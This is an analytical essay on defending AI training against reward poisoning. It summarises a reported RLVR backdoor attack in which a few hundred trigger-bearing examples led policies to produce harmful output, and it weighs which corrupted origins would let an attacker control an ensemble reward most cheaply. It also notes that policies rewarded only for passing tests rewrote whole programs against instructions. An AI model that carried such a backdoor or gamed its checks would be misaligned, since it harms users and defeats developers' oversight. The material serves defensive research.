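A checker can work perfectly and still reward a policy that is acquiring a backdoor. In April 2026, *Backdoors in RLVR* reported an attack that added about 200 corrupted examples to training sets of 8,000 to 13,000 problems without altering the checker. Five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters then produced harmful output on 60% to 76% of harmful requests that contained the trigger, compared with 11% to 26% for models trained without the corrupted examples. Accuracy on ordinary tasks differed by at most 1.5 percentage points between the two groups, so a benchmark would not have revealed the attack. The number of corrupted examples mattered more than their share of the data, as Souly and colleagues had found for other kinds of training.

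The checker made no mistakes in these experiments, but it evaluated only the final answer. A response with harmful content and a correct answer therefore earned the full reward, while a refusal earned none. However, the attack's triggers are long, which makes them easier to detect than a single word, and the researchers used the attack only to bypass safety training. They also found it harder to plant the backdoor through human feedback, because that required poisoning both the reward model and the policy's training data. This is some evidence that an attack is harder when it must corrupt two sources.

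The earlier example with three responses has the same weakness. If the poisoned reward model adds its 3 points to B, the correct answer with the advertisement, B comes first under all four methods. The checker passes B because its answer is right.

| Behavior | What a program can confirm | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | The final answer matches the reference | Whether the reasoning is sound, and what else the response contains |
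| Code | The program passes the supplied tests | Security, readability and behavior on other inputs |
| Advice and tone | Length, format and language | Whether the advice is good, and whether it favors someone's interests |
| Refusals | Whether a set phrase appears | Whether the policy should have refused |
| Honesty on matters with no known answer | Almost nothing | Whether the policy is saying what its evidence supports |

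These gaps appear even when no one has tampered with the training. In a bug-fixing task, Damani and colleagues found that policies rewarded only for passing tests tended to rewrite whole programs, despite instructions not to. When the learned score was added as a second factor in the reward, the policy made small repairs, as human programmers do, and was about as accurate as those trained on tests alone.

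Adding a clean learned score could also help against the attack in *Backdoors in RLVR*, depending on how the rewards are combined. A method that always puts correctness first would still rank a harmful response with the right answer above a refusal, however low the harmful response's learned score. A gate could reduce the harmful response's reward almost to zero, making it nearly equal to the refusal's. To rank the refusal higher, a developer would have to put safety before correctness and use a learned model to judge safety.

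## What independence between reward sources requires

Separate base checkpoints, separate preference data, different makers and exact checkers each block only some of the routes by which one attacker could compromise a whole ensemble. To judge whether a set of sources is independent, a developer needs a definition of independence that covers all of these routes and a way to apply it.

For defense against poisoning, reward sources are independent if no single corrupted origin, and no combination of origins that an attacker could easily corrupt, can control the combined reward. An attacker controls the reward if the corrupted sources can push it outside the range of scores that the uncorrupted sources give. This independence depends on both the sources and the aggregation rule. Five sources with nothing in common are independent under the median but not under the mean, which a single corrupted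 source can control.

Reward sources with different names, makers, architectures or random seeds may still share a checkpoint or a dataset, so these differences don't establish independence. A low measured error correlation doesn't establish it either, because a rare backdoor hardly affects the correlation.

### Finding the smallest set of origins

To apply the definition, a developer can list each source's origins and draw a graph with an arrow from every origin to whatever depends on it. The graph shows which sources each origin can reach. The developer then looks for the smallest sets of origins that together reach enough sources to control the combined reward. Reliability engineers call these minimal cut sets.

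The list should include more than data and checkpoints. *Lifting the Veil on Composition, Risks, and Mitigations* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the language model supply chain, also includes prompts, code, the platforms that host and serve models, and the tools used to train and deploy them. In the literature collected for the survey, 218 papers covered risks from data, models, prompts and code, but only 11 covered platforms and 8 training and deployment tools. A developer who listed only closely studied origins would probably miss some.

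Suppose a panel has these four sources:

| Source | Origins |
|---|---|
| Reward model A | Base 1, Dataset 1 |
| Reward model B | Base 2, Dataset 1 |
| Reward model C | Base 1, Dataset 2 |
| Exact checker | Answer key, checker code |

All four sources give scores between 0 and 1, and the policy's reward is their median, which for four scores is the average of the middle two. Suppose uncorrupted reward models give a good response 0.8 and a bad one 0.3, while the checker gives them 1 and 0. If one reward model is corrupt and gives them 0 and 1, the medians are still 0.8 and 0.3. If two are corrupt, the good response's median falls to 0.4 and the bad one's rises to 0.65. An attacker therefore has to corrupt two sources to make the bad response score higher.

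Dataset 1 influences A and B, and Base 1 influences A and C. An attacker can therefore control the panel by corrupting either one, even though the panel has four members and six origins. The next table shows how several changes affect the smallest number of origins an attacker must corrupt. The last column covers prompts without a checkable answer, where only the reward models can give a score.

| Change | Checkable prompts | Other prompts |
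|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Train B on its own dataset | 1 | 1 |
| Build C on its own base | 1 | 1 |
| Remove A | 2 | 1 |
| Replace A with a model that has its own base and dataset | 2 | 2 |

Replacing A helps most, because A is the only model that shares an origin with both of the others. On checkable prompts, removing A works as well, so a panel of three can be safer than a panel of four. On other prompts, removing A leaves two reward models, and the median of two scores is their mean. Using the second-lowest of the four scores instead of the median would not protect the original panel, because an attacker who corrupted Dataset 1 could still give the good response two scores of 0 and so rank it below the bad one.

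The result depends on how far back the developer traces the graph. If GPT-4 labelled both datasets, GPT-4 is an origin of all three reward models, and giving A a third dataset with GPT-4 labels would not remove it. The program that calculates the median is an origin of the whole reward, whatever sources feed into it. The graph can also exaggerate the danger, because corrupting an origin may not corrupt everything built on it. Nobody has yet established how often a backdoor in a base checkpoint would survive reward model training.

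### Programs written by separate teams

In the late 1970s, computer scientists addressed a similar problem in software by proposing N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority's output. If three programs each fail on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, a majority fails on about three inputs in a million.

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a missile-defense program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran all 27 on the same million tests. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right more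 than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if programs with those failure rates had failed independently, and on two of those tests eight programs failed.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program, and all the shared faults the researchers analyzed appeared at both universities. For example, four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the programs' limited precision. Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had described it inaccurately.

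Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why separate teams would fail together. Consider all the programmers who might have written the program, and let θ(x) be the share of them whose version would fail on input x. If a developer picks two programmers separately, both versions fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs,

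P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E is the average and Var the variance. Independence would require Var(θ) to be zero, so every input would have to be equally hard. Keeping the teams apart can't achieve that.

Even rare joint failures can greatly reduce the benefit of redundancy. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical examples, the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000, and no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five versions would fail less than once in a billion inputs. Because the example assumes that some inputs are harder than others, reaching that rate takes 17 versions. On inputs where more than half of all programs fail, adding versions makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

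A poisoned dataset can create such inputs for reward models. If most reward models a developer might download have learned from it, θ is above one half on prompts that contain the trigger. Choosing more models at random from that supply then makes a corrupt majority more likely.

### Requiring the methods to differ

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to teams that must use different methods. If θ_A and θ_B describe the difficulty of each input under methods A and B, then

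P(both fail) = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is negative if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. In the earlier example of question difficulty, two models that each erred on 10% of the easy half of a test and 70% of the hard half were both wrong 25% of the time, compared with 16% under independence. If one had the opposite pattern, they would both be wrong only 7% of the time. Requiring different methods can therefore make shared errors rarer than they would be under independence, at least in theory. In *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, Littlewood reached the same conclusion for hardware components whose failure rates vary with their surroundings.

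A checker and a reward model are plausibly such a pair, since checkers tend to reject correct answers and reward models tend to accept wrong ones. But a median of three needs two of its three sources to work, and for that case Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for choosing the best combination of methods without assumptions that nobody can check in practice.

These models describe honest mistakes. Against poisoning, the equivalent of requiring different methods is deciding in advance which base models, datasets and labellers each source may use. Knight and Leveson pointed out that hardware designers already look for causes that could disable several components together and change the design to remove them, as a developer does by replacing reward model A. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

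### Programs written by AI

AI has made it easy to produce separate versions of a program, and two groups tested in 2026 whether such versions fail independently. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had 12 language models solve 224 programming problems in five programming languages (*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, 2026). They discarded programs that failed basic tests and combined the rest by majority vote. They then calculated the vote's actual improvement as a share of the improvement expected if the programs failed independently.

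| Programs combined | Three versions | Five versions |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 43% | 44% |
| Same model | 27% | 24% |
| At least two different models | 44% | 44% |

Varying the model mattered much more than varying the programming language or the prompt. The least correlated pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 59% with three versions and 69% with five. But no combination was more reliable than the best single model. The calculation treats all tests within a problem as equally hard, so part of the shortfall comes from the variation in difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described.

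Nogueira and colleagues also examined about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, yet most had taken the same misguided shortcut. Two reward models could likewise respond differently to the same poisoned data, which would make their errors look unrelated.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents and the original specification. Agents from several companies wrote 48 programs, in three languages, that passed the initial 200 tests. At least two programs failed on 429 of the million further tests, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs from different agents, in different languages, failed on exactly the same tests. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for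 the smallest circle that contains them.

Majority voting still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a group of three failed 131 times. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419 times. These figures are almost exactly what one would expect if 18 of the 48 programs shared a fault that appeared on 419 tests. A random group of three would include at least two of those 18 programs about 31% of the time, which gives an average of about 131 failures. Voting removed nearly all the failures peculiar to one program, but it could not correct the shared fault when at least two members of a group had it. The average improved because most programs did not have the fault, which would not be true of a panel if a poisoned origin reached most of its members.

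### Tracing origins through records and test poisons

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, conclude that engineers can't assume software versions are independent and have to assess how dependent they are, which is difficult. For reward sources, the easiest place to start is provenance records, which should give the exact version of every checkpoint, dataset and code library, and identify who or what wrote, labelled and filtered the data. A developer can confirm that a file is the one in the record by checking its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents.

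Research often falls short of this. Afrin and Shihab loaded their reward models by name without recording the versions, and they acknowledge that nobody can now tell which ones they used. If someone had replaced one of the files on the hosting platform, nobody could detect it from their records.

Records show only the overlaps that suppliers declare, so they miss cases such as a contractor's staff secretly using GPT-4 to label responses. A search for duplicate text can uncover some copying between datasets, but not a shared labeller. A matching hash doesn't show that a file is clean, because the file may have been poisoned before anyone recorded its hash.

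Records also don't show how strongly an origin affects a source. A developer could measure this with a test poison, a harmless preference tied to a meaningless word. They would add it to a private copy of one origin, rebuild the sources that depend on that origin, and check which sources' scores change when the word appears. If a test poison in Base 1 had no effect on A or C after preference training, the shared base would be somewhat less worrying. If it changed both sources' scores, the developer would know that the graph's arrows from Base 1 to A and C represent actual influence.

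This test requires retraining, so a developer can't run it on another company's reward model without that company's data and code. A negative result applies only to the type and amount of poison the developer tried, and a real attacker may have designed more durable poison. The test measures whether corruption could spread, so it can't detect a backdoor that an attacker has already planted with a different trigger.

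### Fresh human labels

To look for existing errors, a developer can recruit new people to judge a sample of responses and compare their judgements with the combined reward. The attacker had no chance to corrupt these new labels in advance. The comparison can reveal a preference shared by the reward sources for long or confident answers, though the new labellers may have some of the same human biases as the old ones.

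They are much less likely to reveal a rare backdoor. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger. A random sample of 10,000 comparisons has a 37% chance of containing no triggered prompt, and it takes about 30,000 to reduce that chance to 5%. At the five minutes per comparison that Gleave and Irving assumed, 30,000 comparisons take 2,500 hours. That sample would contain about three triggered prompts on average, and a developer could easily mistake three disagreements for ordinary noise.

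Sampling from the training prompts is better than using a benchmark because the trigger is more likely to appear in them. The developer can also concentrate on responses with unusually high rewards. But no number of labels will reveal a trigger that never appears in the sampled prompts.

Engineers of safety-critical software have a similar problem. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates such software requires. An attacker who poisons rewards makes the problem worse by choosing where the failures occur.

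### The two-anchor audit

Afrin and Shihab use two anchors so that an anchor's own errors won't pass for errors of the ensemble. For each prompt, the developer takes two responses and subtracts an anchor's score from the ensemble's score for each. The difference between the two results removes any error that is constant for the prompt. Let Z and Z′ be the ensemble's remaining errors on the two responses, and let η₁ and η₁′ be the errors of anchor 1. Then

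Δ₁ = (Z − Z′) − (η₁ − η₁′)

Δ₂ = (Z − Z′) − (η₂ − η₂′)

where Δ₂ is the same quantity for anchor 2. When the developer multiplies Δ₁ by Δ₂ and averages over many prompts, the terms that involve the anchors' errors cancel, and half the average equals Var(Z), the variance of the ensemble's error. In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625, the estimate from one anchor rose from 0.621 to 1.626 as the researchers made the anchor noisier. The two-anchor estimate stayed between 0.621 and 0.623.

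The terms cancel only if each anchor's error averages zero for each prompt and is uncorrelated with both the ensemble's error and the other anchor's error. The simulation satisfied these conditions by design. Afrin and Shihab warn that closely related language models are not independent anchors just because their checkpoints have different names, and they recommend anchors of different kinds, such as an exact checker and a separate judge. When they tested two reward models from different families as possible anchors, the models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on arithmetic questions but −0.21 on open-ended prompts without a checkable answer, where the two models tended to prefer different responses.

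Poisoning can break these conditions and make the ensemble look safe. If anchor 1 was trained on the same poisoned dataset as the ensemble, both overrate the bad response, and the planted error cancels out of Δ₁. The error remains in Δ₂, but its product with Δ₁ averages to zero because Δ₁ no longer contains it. One contaminated anchor can therefore hide a backdoor even if the other is clean. Before using the audit, a developer has to trace the anchors' origins as carefully as the panel's.

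The audit also needs a great deal of data. Afrin and Shihab tried it on arithmetic questions with 80 pairs of responses, using exact answers as one anchor and a Llama-based reward model as the other. Their typical estimate of the variance was 0.017. For m pairs, the margin they add to allow for sampling error is

4 · √(log(1/0.025) / 2m)

With 80 pairs the margin is about 0.61, much larger than the estimate itself. Reducing it to 0.017 would take about 100,000 pairs, or 200,000 responses that both anchors have to score. That is feasible when both anchors are programs or models, but very expensive when one is a group of people.

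An audit of even 100,000 pairs would mainly estimate ordinary error precisely. Afrin and Shihab's guarantee for best-of-K sampling has a second term, which allows for extreme errors and doesn't shrink as the audit grows. For 32 candidates and the score range they used, this term is about 4.8, although no error can exceed 2. A rare trigger also hardly affects the variance, just as it hardly affects error correlation.

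### When every model has learned from the web

Learned rewards probably cannot be completely independent, because nearly all language models train on overlapping collections of web text. If the web counts as an origin, it reaches reward models A, B and C in every version of the panel, so by a strict count an attacker always needs to corrupt only one origin.

The definition of independence also refers to cost, and some origins are much harder to corrupt than others. A developer can estimate the cost of corrupting each origin and look for the set that controls the reward at the lowest total cost. Suppose that corrupting a dataset costs 1 unit, an answer key or checker code 5, a base checkpoint 20, and enough of the web to matter 50.

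| Panel | Cheapest attack on checkable prompts | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Dataset 1 | 1 |
| C on its own base | Dataset 1 | 1 |
| B on its own dataset | Any two datasets | 2 |
| A replaced by a fully separate model | Any two datasets | 2 |

The web is a common origin in all four panels, but it is never the easiest target. Training B on its own dataset now helps as much as replacing A, although it made no difference when every origin counted equally. An attacker who corrupts Base 1 can still control that panel, but this takes ten times as much effort as corrupting two datasets. At this point, the developer would gain more by protecting the data than by removing the shared base.

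The real difficulty of corrupting each target is much less certain. A public preference dataset that accepts outside contributions is probably among the easiest. The security of a small code library may depend on one maintainer's account. A developer who downloads a reward model by name, without specifying a version, also depends on the security of the account that published it. Corrupting a large company's checkpoint should usually be harder, because the attacker has to break into the company or influence its training data. Labelling instructions are easy to protect, even when several datasets share them, because a few people can read them in full.

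Web text is the hardest origin to place on this scale. Its size may offer little protection, given Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. But the attacker would have to get those documents into the training text of several companies, and the effect would then have to survive later training and change how a reward model scores responses. If that were easy, reward models from different companies would offer much less protection than you would expect from their separate datasets and checkpoints, and only sources such as exact checkers would remain out of the attacker's reach.

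## Diversity within one developer and across developers

Diversifying reward signals can keep an attacker from controlling a particular training run, and it can limit how many developers' models fail together. If every developer uses the same panel of reward sources, the panel can protect individual runs but do little to prevent models from failing together.

### Ten developers

Suppose that ten developers each train one policy and that no two reward sources share an origin. Some developers use a single reward model. Others use the median of a panel of five, so an attacker has to corrupt three members to control the reward. The table compares five arrangements. For the overlapping panels, ten sources are arranged in a circle, and each developer starts at a different source and uses it and the next four.

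| Arrangement | Sources in use | Most developers reached by corrupting one source | Most reached by corrupting three | Sources an attacker needs to reach all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model for everyone | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| A different reward model for each | 10 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| The same panel of five for everyone | 5 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Overlapping panels of five | 10 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| A separate panel of five for each | 50 | 0 | 1 | 30 |

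If all ten developers adopt the same panel, each run is better protected than with a single reward model, but a successful attack reaches all ten. If each developer uses a different single reward model, corrupting one source always succeeds but reaches only one developer. The shared panel therefore makes it harder to attack one particular developer but easier to attack all ten.

Suppose each source has a 5% chance of being corrupt, as in the earlier calculation. With ten different reward models, an average of 0.5 runs are corrupt. With the shared panel, the average is about 0.012, but all ten runs fail together. The shared panel is the better choice unless ten simultaneous failures cause more than about 430 times as much harm as one failure. That threshold would be lower if attackers preferred sources with many users.

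Overlapping panels need no more sources than ten different reward models do. Each training run is as safe as it would be with the shared panel, but corrupting three sources affects at most three developers. The main difficulty is that the developers have to coordinate.

Financial regulators have a similar problem. A bank that spreads its investments is less likely to fail, but if many banks spread them in the same way, several are more likely to fail together. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (2011) suggests that regulators could encourage banks to diversify differently from one another.

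### Two firms and a better algorithm

Developers might all choose the same reward source even when they would be better off as a group choosing different ones. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows how the same kind of problem can arise in hiring.

Kleinberg and Raghavan model two firms that each hire one person from the same group of candidates. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with an algorithm that gives every user the same ranking. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions, some such algorithm is the better choice for each firm whatever the other does, even though both firms would hire better people on average if neither used it.

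The proof starts with a firm whose rival uses the algorithm. If the algorithm were only as accurate as the firm's own evaluator, the firm would prefer the evaluator. When the firm hires second, the evaluator gives it a fresh first choice, while the algorithm usually gives it a second choice, and the first condition is that the fresh first choice is better on average. As the algorithm becomes more accurate, the firm eventually becomes indifferent between the two, so it can switch to its evaluator without losing anything. If the rival also switches to its own, less accurate evaluator, it takes the best candidate less often and leaves better ones behind, which is the second condition. Both firms are then better off than when they shared the algorithm. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate than at the point of indifference, each firm strictly prefers it, but together they are still worse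 off than if both used their own evaluators.

The loss from sharing an algorithm can be small. In one example with three candidates, the firms did about 4% worse with the shared algorithm. In another, with three firms and four candidates, the average value of a hire fell from 0.552 to 0.551. Under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula from pairs to whole rankings, sharing an equally accurate ranking causes no loss.

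Only some of the model's assumptions fit the choice of a reward model.

| Assumption | Choice of a reward model |
|---|---|
| Each firm decides for itself | Usually true |
| The shared option is more accurate than the private ones | Often true for developers with little preference data |
| Private evaluators err independently | Doubtful, since private reward models may use the same public data and checkpoints |
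| A candidate hired by one firm is unavailable to the other | False, since two developers can reward the same answer |
| Errors are accidental, and firms know how accurate each option is | False if someone has poisoned a source |

The fourth assumption matters most, because the loss in the theorem arises when the second firm has to choose from what the first has left. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that developers who share a reward model will train worse policies, though it does show how individually sensible choices can leave a group worse off. With reward poisoning, the group's loss would come from many models failing together, a kind of shock that Kleinberg and Raghavan deliberately left out.

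Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, prove that in a more general version of the hiring model, selfish choices never reduce the total value of the people hired to less than half of the best achievable. The guarantee requires every ranking to be at least as likely to put two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one. If the right order can be as little as 1 − δ times as likely as the wrong one, the factor of 2 becomes

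1 + 1/(1 − δ)²

A source that orders some pairs correctly only one time in ten has 1 − δ = 1/9, which raises the factor from 2 to 82. If a source can get a pair wrong every time, the possible loss grows with the number of firms. A poisoned reward model can get triggered pairs wrong nearly every time, so the reassuring result would not apply to it even if reward models otherwise fitted the hiring model.

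### Shared components and shared failures

Developers don't have to use the same reward model to fail together. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, extend the idea of monoculture to systems that share only some parts, such as training data. Their component-sharing hypothesis is that systems with common parts will more often all fail the same people. They call this outcome homogenization and measure it as

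share of people whom every system fails / product of the systems' individual failure rates

If the failures were independent, the expected value would be 1. For example, if three systems each fail 10% of people, the product of their failure rates is 0.1%. If all three fail the same 0.5% of people, the measure is 0.5% divided by 0.1%, or 5.

To test the effect of shared data, the researchers trained models for several prediction tasks about the same people, such as whether they had a job or health insurance. They trained the models either all on the same sample of people or each on its own sample of the same size from the same population. Across three datasets and four types of model, the shared sample generally increased homogenization, although in some cases it made no difference or reduced it. The models' individual error rates were almost identical in both conditions, so accuracy figures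 would not have revealed the problem. In the census data, averaging over racial groups also hid most of the homogenization. This suggests that auditing reward models by broad category of prompt could miss specific prompts on which they all fail.

Both conditions used the same tasks, so differences in task difficulty, which complicate other claims about excess agreement, can't easily explain the gap. The gap shrank as the samples grew, because large samples from one population resemble each other. Two large preference datasets from the same kind of labellers may likewise lead to much the same unintentional mistakes, though they would still be separate targets for an attacker.

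The results for shared foundation models, the large pretrained models that developers adapt to many tasks, were mixed. On two image tasks, models trained from scratch were more homogeneous than models built on a shared foundation model, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the foundation model's much broader training data kept the models built on it from learning the quirks of the small image dataset. For both images and text, freezing the foundation model and training only a new final layer led to more homogenization than fine-tuning the whole model. This fits the concern about reward models that are only separate heads on one frozen base. But the experiments measured ordinary errors, so they don't show whether fine-tuning would remove a backdoor from a shared base.

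### Separate errors from one dataset

If collecting separate data is too expensive, developers might hope to train several accurate models on one dataset that make different errors from one another. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, study when this is possible for models that give yes-or-no answers. Their goal is k models that are each accurate but rarely all wrong on the same input.

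Cohen and colleagues distinguish errors caused by the data from errors caused by random choices during training. If a group is missing from the data, every model trained on it may fail that group, whatever its random seed. More data makes such a gap less likely, just as a larger audit is less likely to miss a rare trigger. If a dataset would contain one member of the group on average, seven times as much data reduces the chance of missing the group from about 37% to 0.1%. They prove that in the worst case, every learning method needs this extra data. For the probability that all the models fail on a particular input to be at most γ, the dataset has to grow by a factor proportional to log(1/γ).

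Errors that depend on the random seed are easier to separate. The paper's solution is a learning algorithm that is replicable, which means that with a fixed seed it gives nearly the same predictions whichever sample of data it receives. Suppose that for any given input, its predictions from two samples differ with probability at most ρ, and that a single run is wrong on that input with probability q, which is below one half. Then k runs with fresh seeds on the same dataset are all wrong with probability at most

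(2q + √ρ)ᵏ

This holds for a fraction of at least 1 − √ρ of possible datasets. With q = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01, all five runs are wrong at once at most 0.24% of the time for at least 90% of datasets.

A replicable algorithm needs a great deal of data. The amount grows at least roughly as 1/ρ², which is 10,000 for ρ = 0.01, before counting other factors. Training five models on five separate samples takes only five times the data of one. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend separate samples unless a developer needs replicability for another reason. Even splitting one dataset in half can help. When the class of models considered contains a perfect predictor, training two models on separate halves guarantees a limit on how often both are wrong, and this limit is lower by a logarithmic factor than the worst-case error of one model trained on all the data.

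The paper also covers shared base checkpoints. Suppose one base in ten has a blind spot that makes every model built on it fail on a certain input, while models built on other bases never do. The probability that five models all fail on that input is 10% if they share one randomly chosen base, and 0.001% if each model's base is chosen independently.

These proofs assume that the data contain no false preference pairs. Such pairs would act like an unrepresentative sample, which neither new random seeds nor splitting the data can reliably correct.

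### Who pays for diversity and who benefits

A developer that leaves a widely used reward source may protect others more than itself. Suppose all ten developers use one reward model with a 5% chance of being corrupt, and the harm to the public grows with the square of the number of policies that fail together. The expected harm is 0.05 × 10², or 5. If one developer switches to a separate reward model with the same 5% risk, the expected harm falls to about 4.1. The developer that switched has paid for the change, but its own risk is still 5%.

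Leaderboards also encourage developers to choose the same sources. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists 21 leading reward models, and seven of them, including the one in first place, came from Skywork. Those seven are built on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, so a developer could assemble a panel with three different bases and still depend entirely on Skywork.

However, a small lead on a leaderboard is a weak reason to choose a model. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a higher score on the original RewardBench did not always lead to a more helpful policy, perhaps because most scores were already above 90. Malik and colleagues also found that results can get significantly worse when the reward model and the policy come from different model families. This gives developers with different policies a reason to use different reward models, which limits how many fail together.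 But it discourages each developer from mixing base models within its own panel and increases the risk that the policy and its reward model share a poisoned base.

Cost is a stronger reason to share. In the *Nemotron-Cascade* experiments, a 72-billion-parameter reward model produced better policies than a 7-billion-parameter one, and many developers can't afford to train one that large. Separate preference data is expensive too. At five minutes per judgement, a dataset of 10,000 pairs with three judges each takes 2,500 hours of work. The ten sources for overlapping panels would take 25,000 hours, and fifty separate sources would take 125,000. No developer has much reason to pay for its share when most of the benefit goes to others, so a public funder or an industry group may have to pay instead.

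### The case for a few well-audited sources

Critics of diversification can argue that this money would be better spent securing a few shared sources. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) make a related defense of monoculture in hiring, pointing out that a shared algorithm can itself be an ensemble. In their simulations, firms that shared the average of many evaluations hired slightly better people than firms that each used their own evaluation, and both did better than firms that shared a single evaluation. The simulated evaluations had independent errors, which Hedden and Raghavan consider unrealistic. They also argue that discrimination may be easier to detect and correct when one algorithm determines the results than when many interact.

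Part of Hedden and Raghavan's defense depends on each candidate being able to take only one job. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people are left without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. They acknowledge that this does not apply to film awards, for example, where every jury can choose the same actor. Reward models are more like film awards, since ten developers can all reward the same bad answer.

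The paper even contains an argument for diversity in cases where choices don't exclude one another. Suppose people repeatedly choose between two options and always pick the one with the better record so far. If everyone sees the same record, a run of bad luck can make them all abandon the better option for good. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, several groups with separate records are less likely to misidentify the better option once someone pools their results. Developers with different reward models could similarly compare their policies and notice that one behaves strangely, provided the comparison includes the trigger. If they all used the same corrupt panel, they would have no unaffected policy to compare with.

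The auditing argument for concentration is harder to answer. Suppose careful auditing reduces each source's chance of being corrupt to 1% in a shared panel of five, while the same effort spread over fifty sources leaves each with a 10% chance. The shared panel then has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of a corrupt majority. With ten separate panels of five, the chance that at least one has a corrupt majority is about 8%. The shared panel would be safer unless ten simultaneous failures did almost 9,000 times as much harm as one.

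The 1% figure is the weak point of this calculation because ordinary tests miss rare backdoors and provenance records can be incomplete. A panel that everyone uses is also a more valuable target, so an attacker may spend enough to cancel the benefit of the extra auditing.

Researchers could measure how well auditing works by planting harmless test poisons in private copies of many reward sources and giving audit teams a fixed number of hours to find them. Some teams would examine five sources and others fifty. If the teams with five sources found nearly all the poisons and the teams with fifty found few, this would favor a small number of shared sources. If both missed most of the poisons, diversity would be the safer choice, because it limits the damage from undetected corruption.

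The choice also depends on how quickly developers could recover from poisoning. A corrupt shared source only has to be replaced once, but every developer that used it would still have to retrain or withdraw the policies trained on it. Records of which reward sources each deployed model used would show how many policies are affected, but public download counts cannot.
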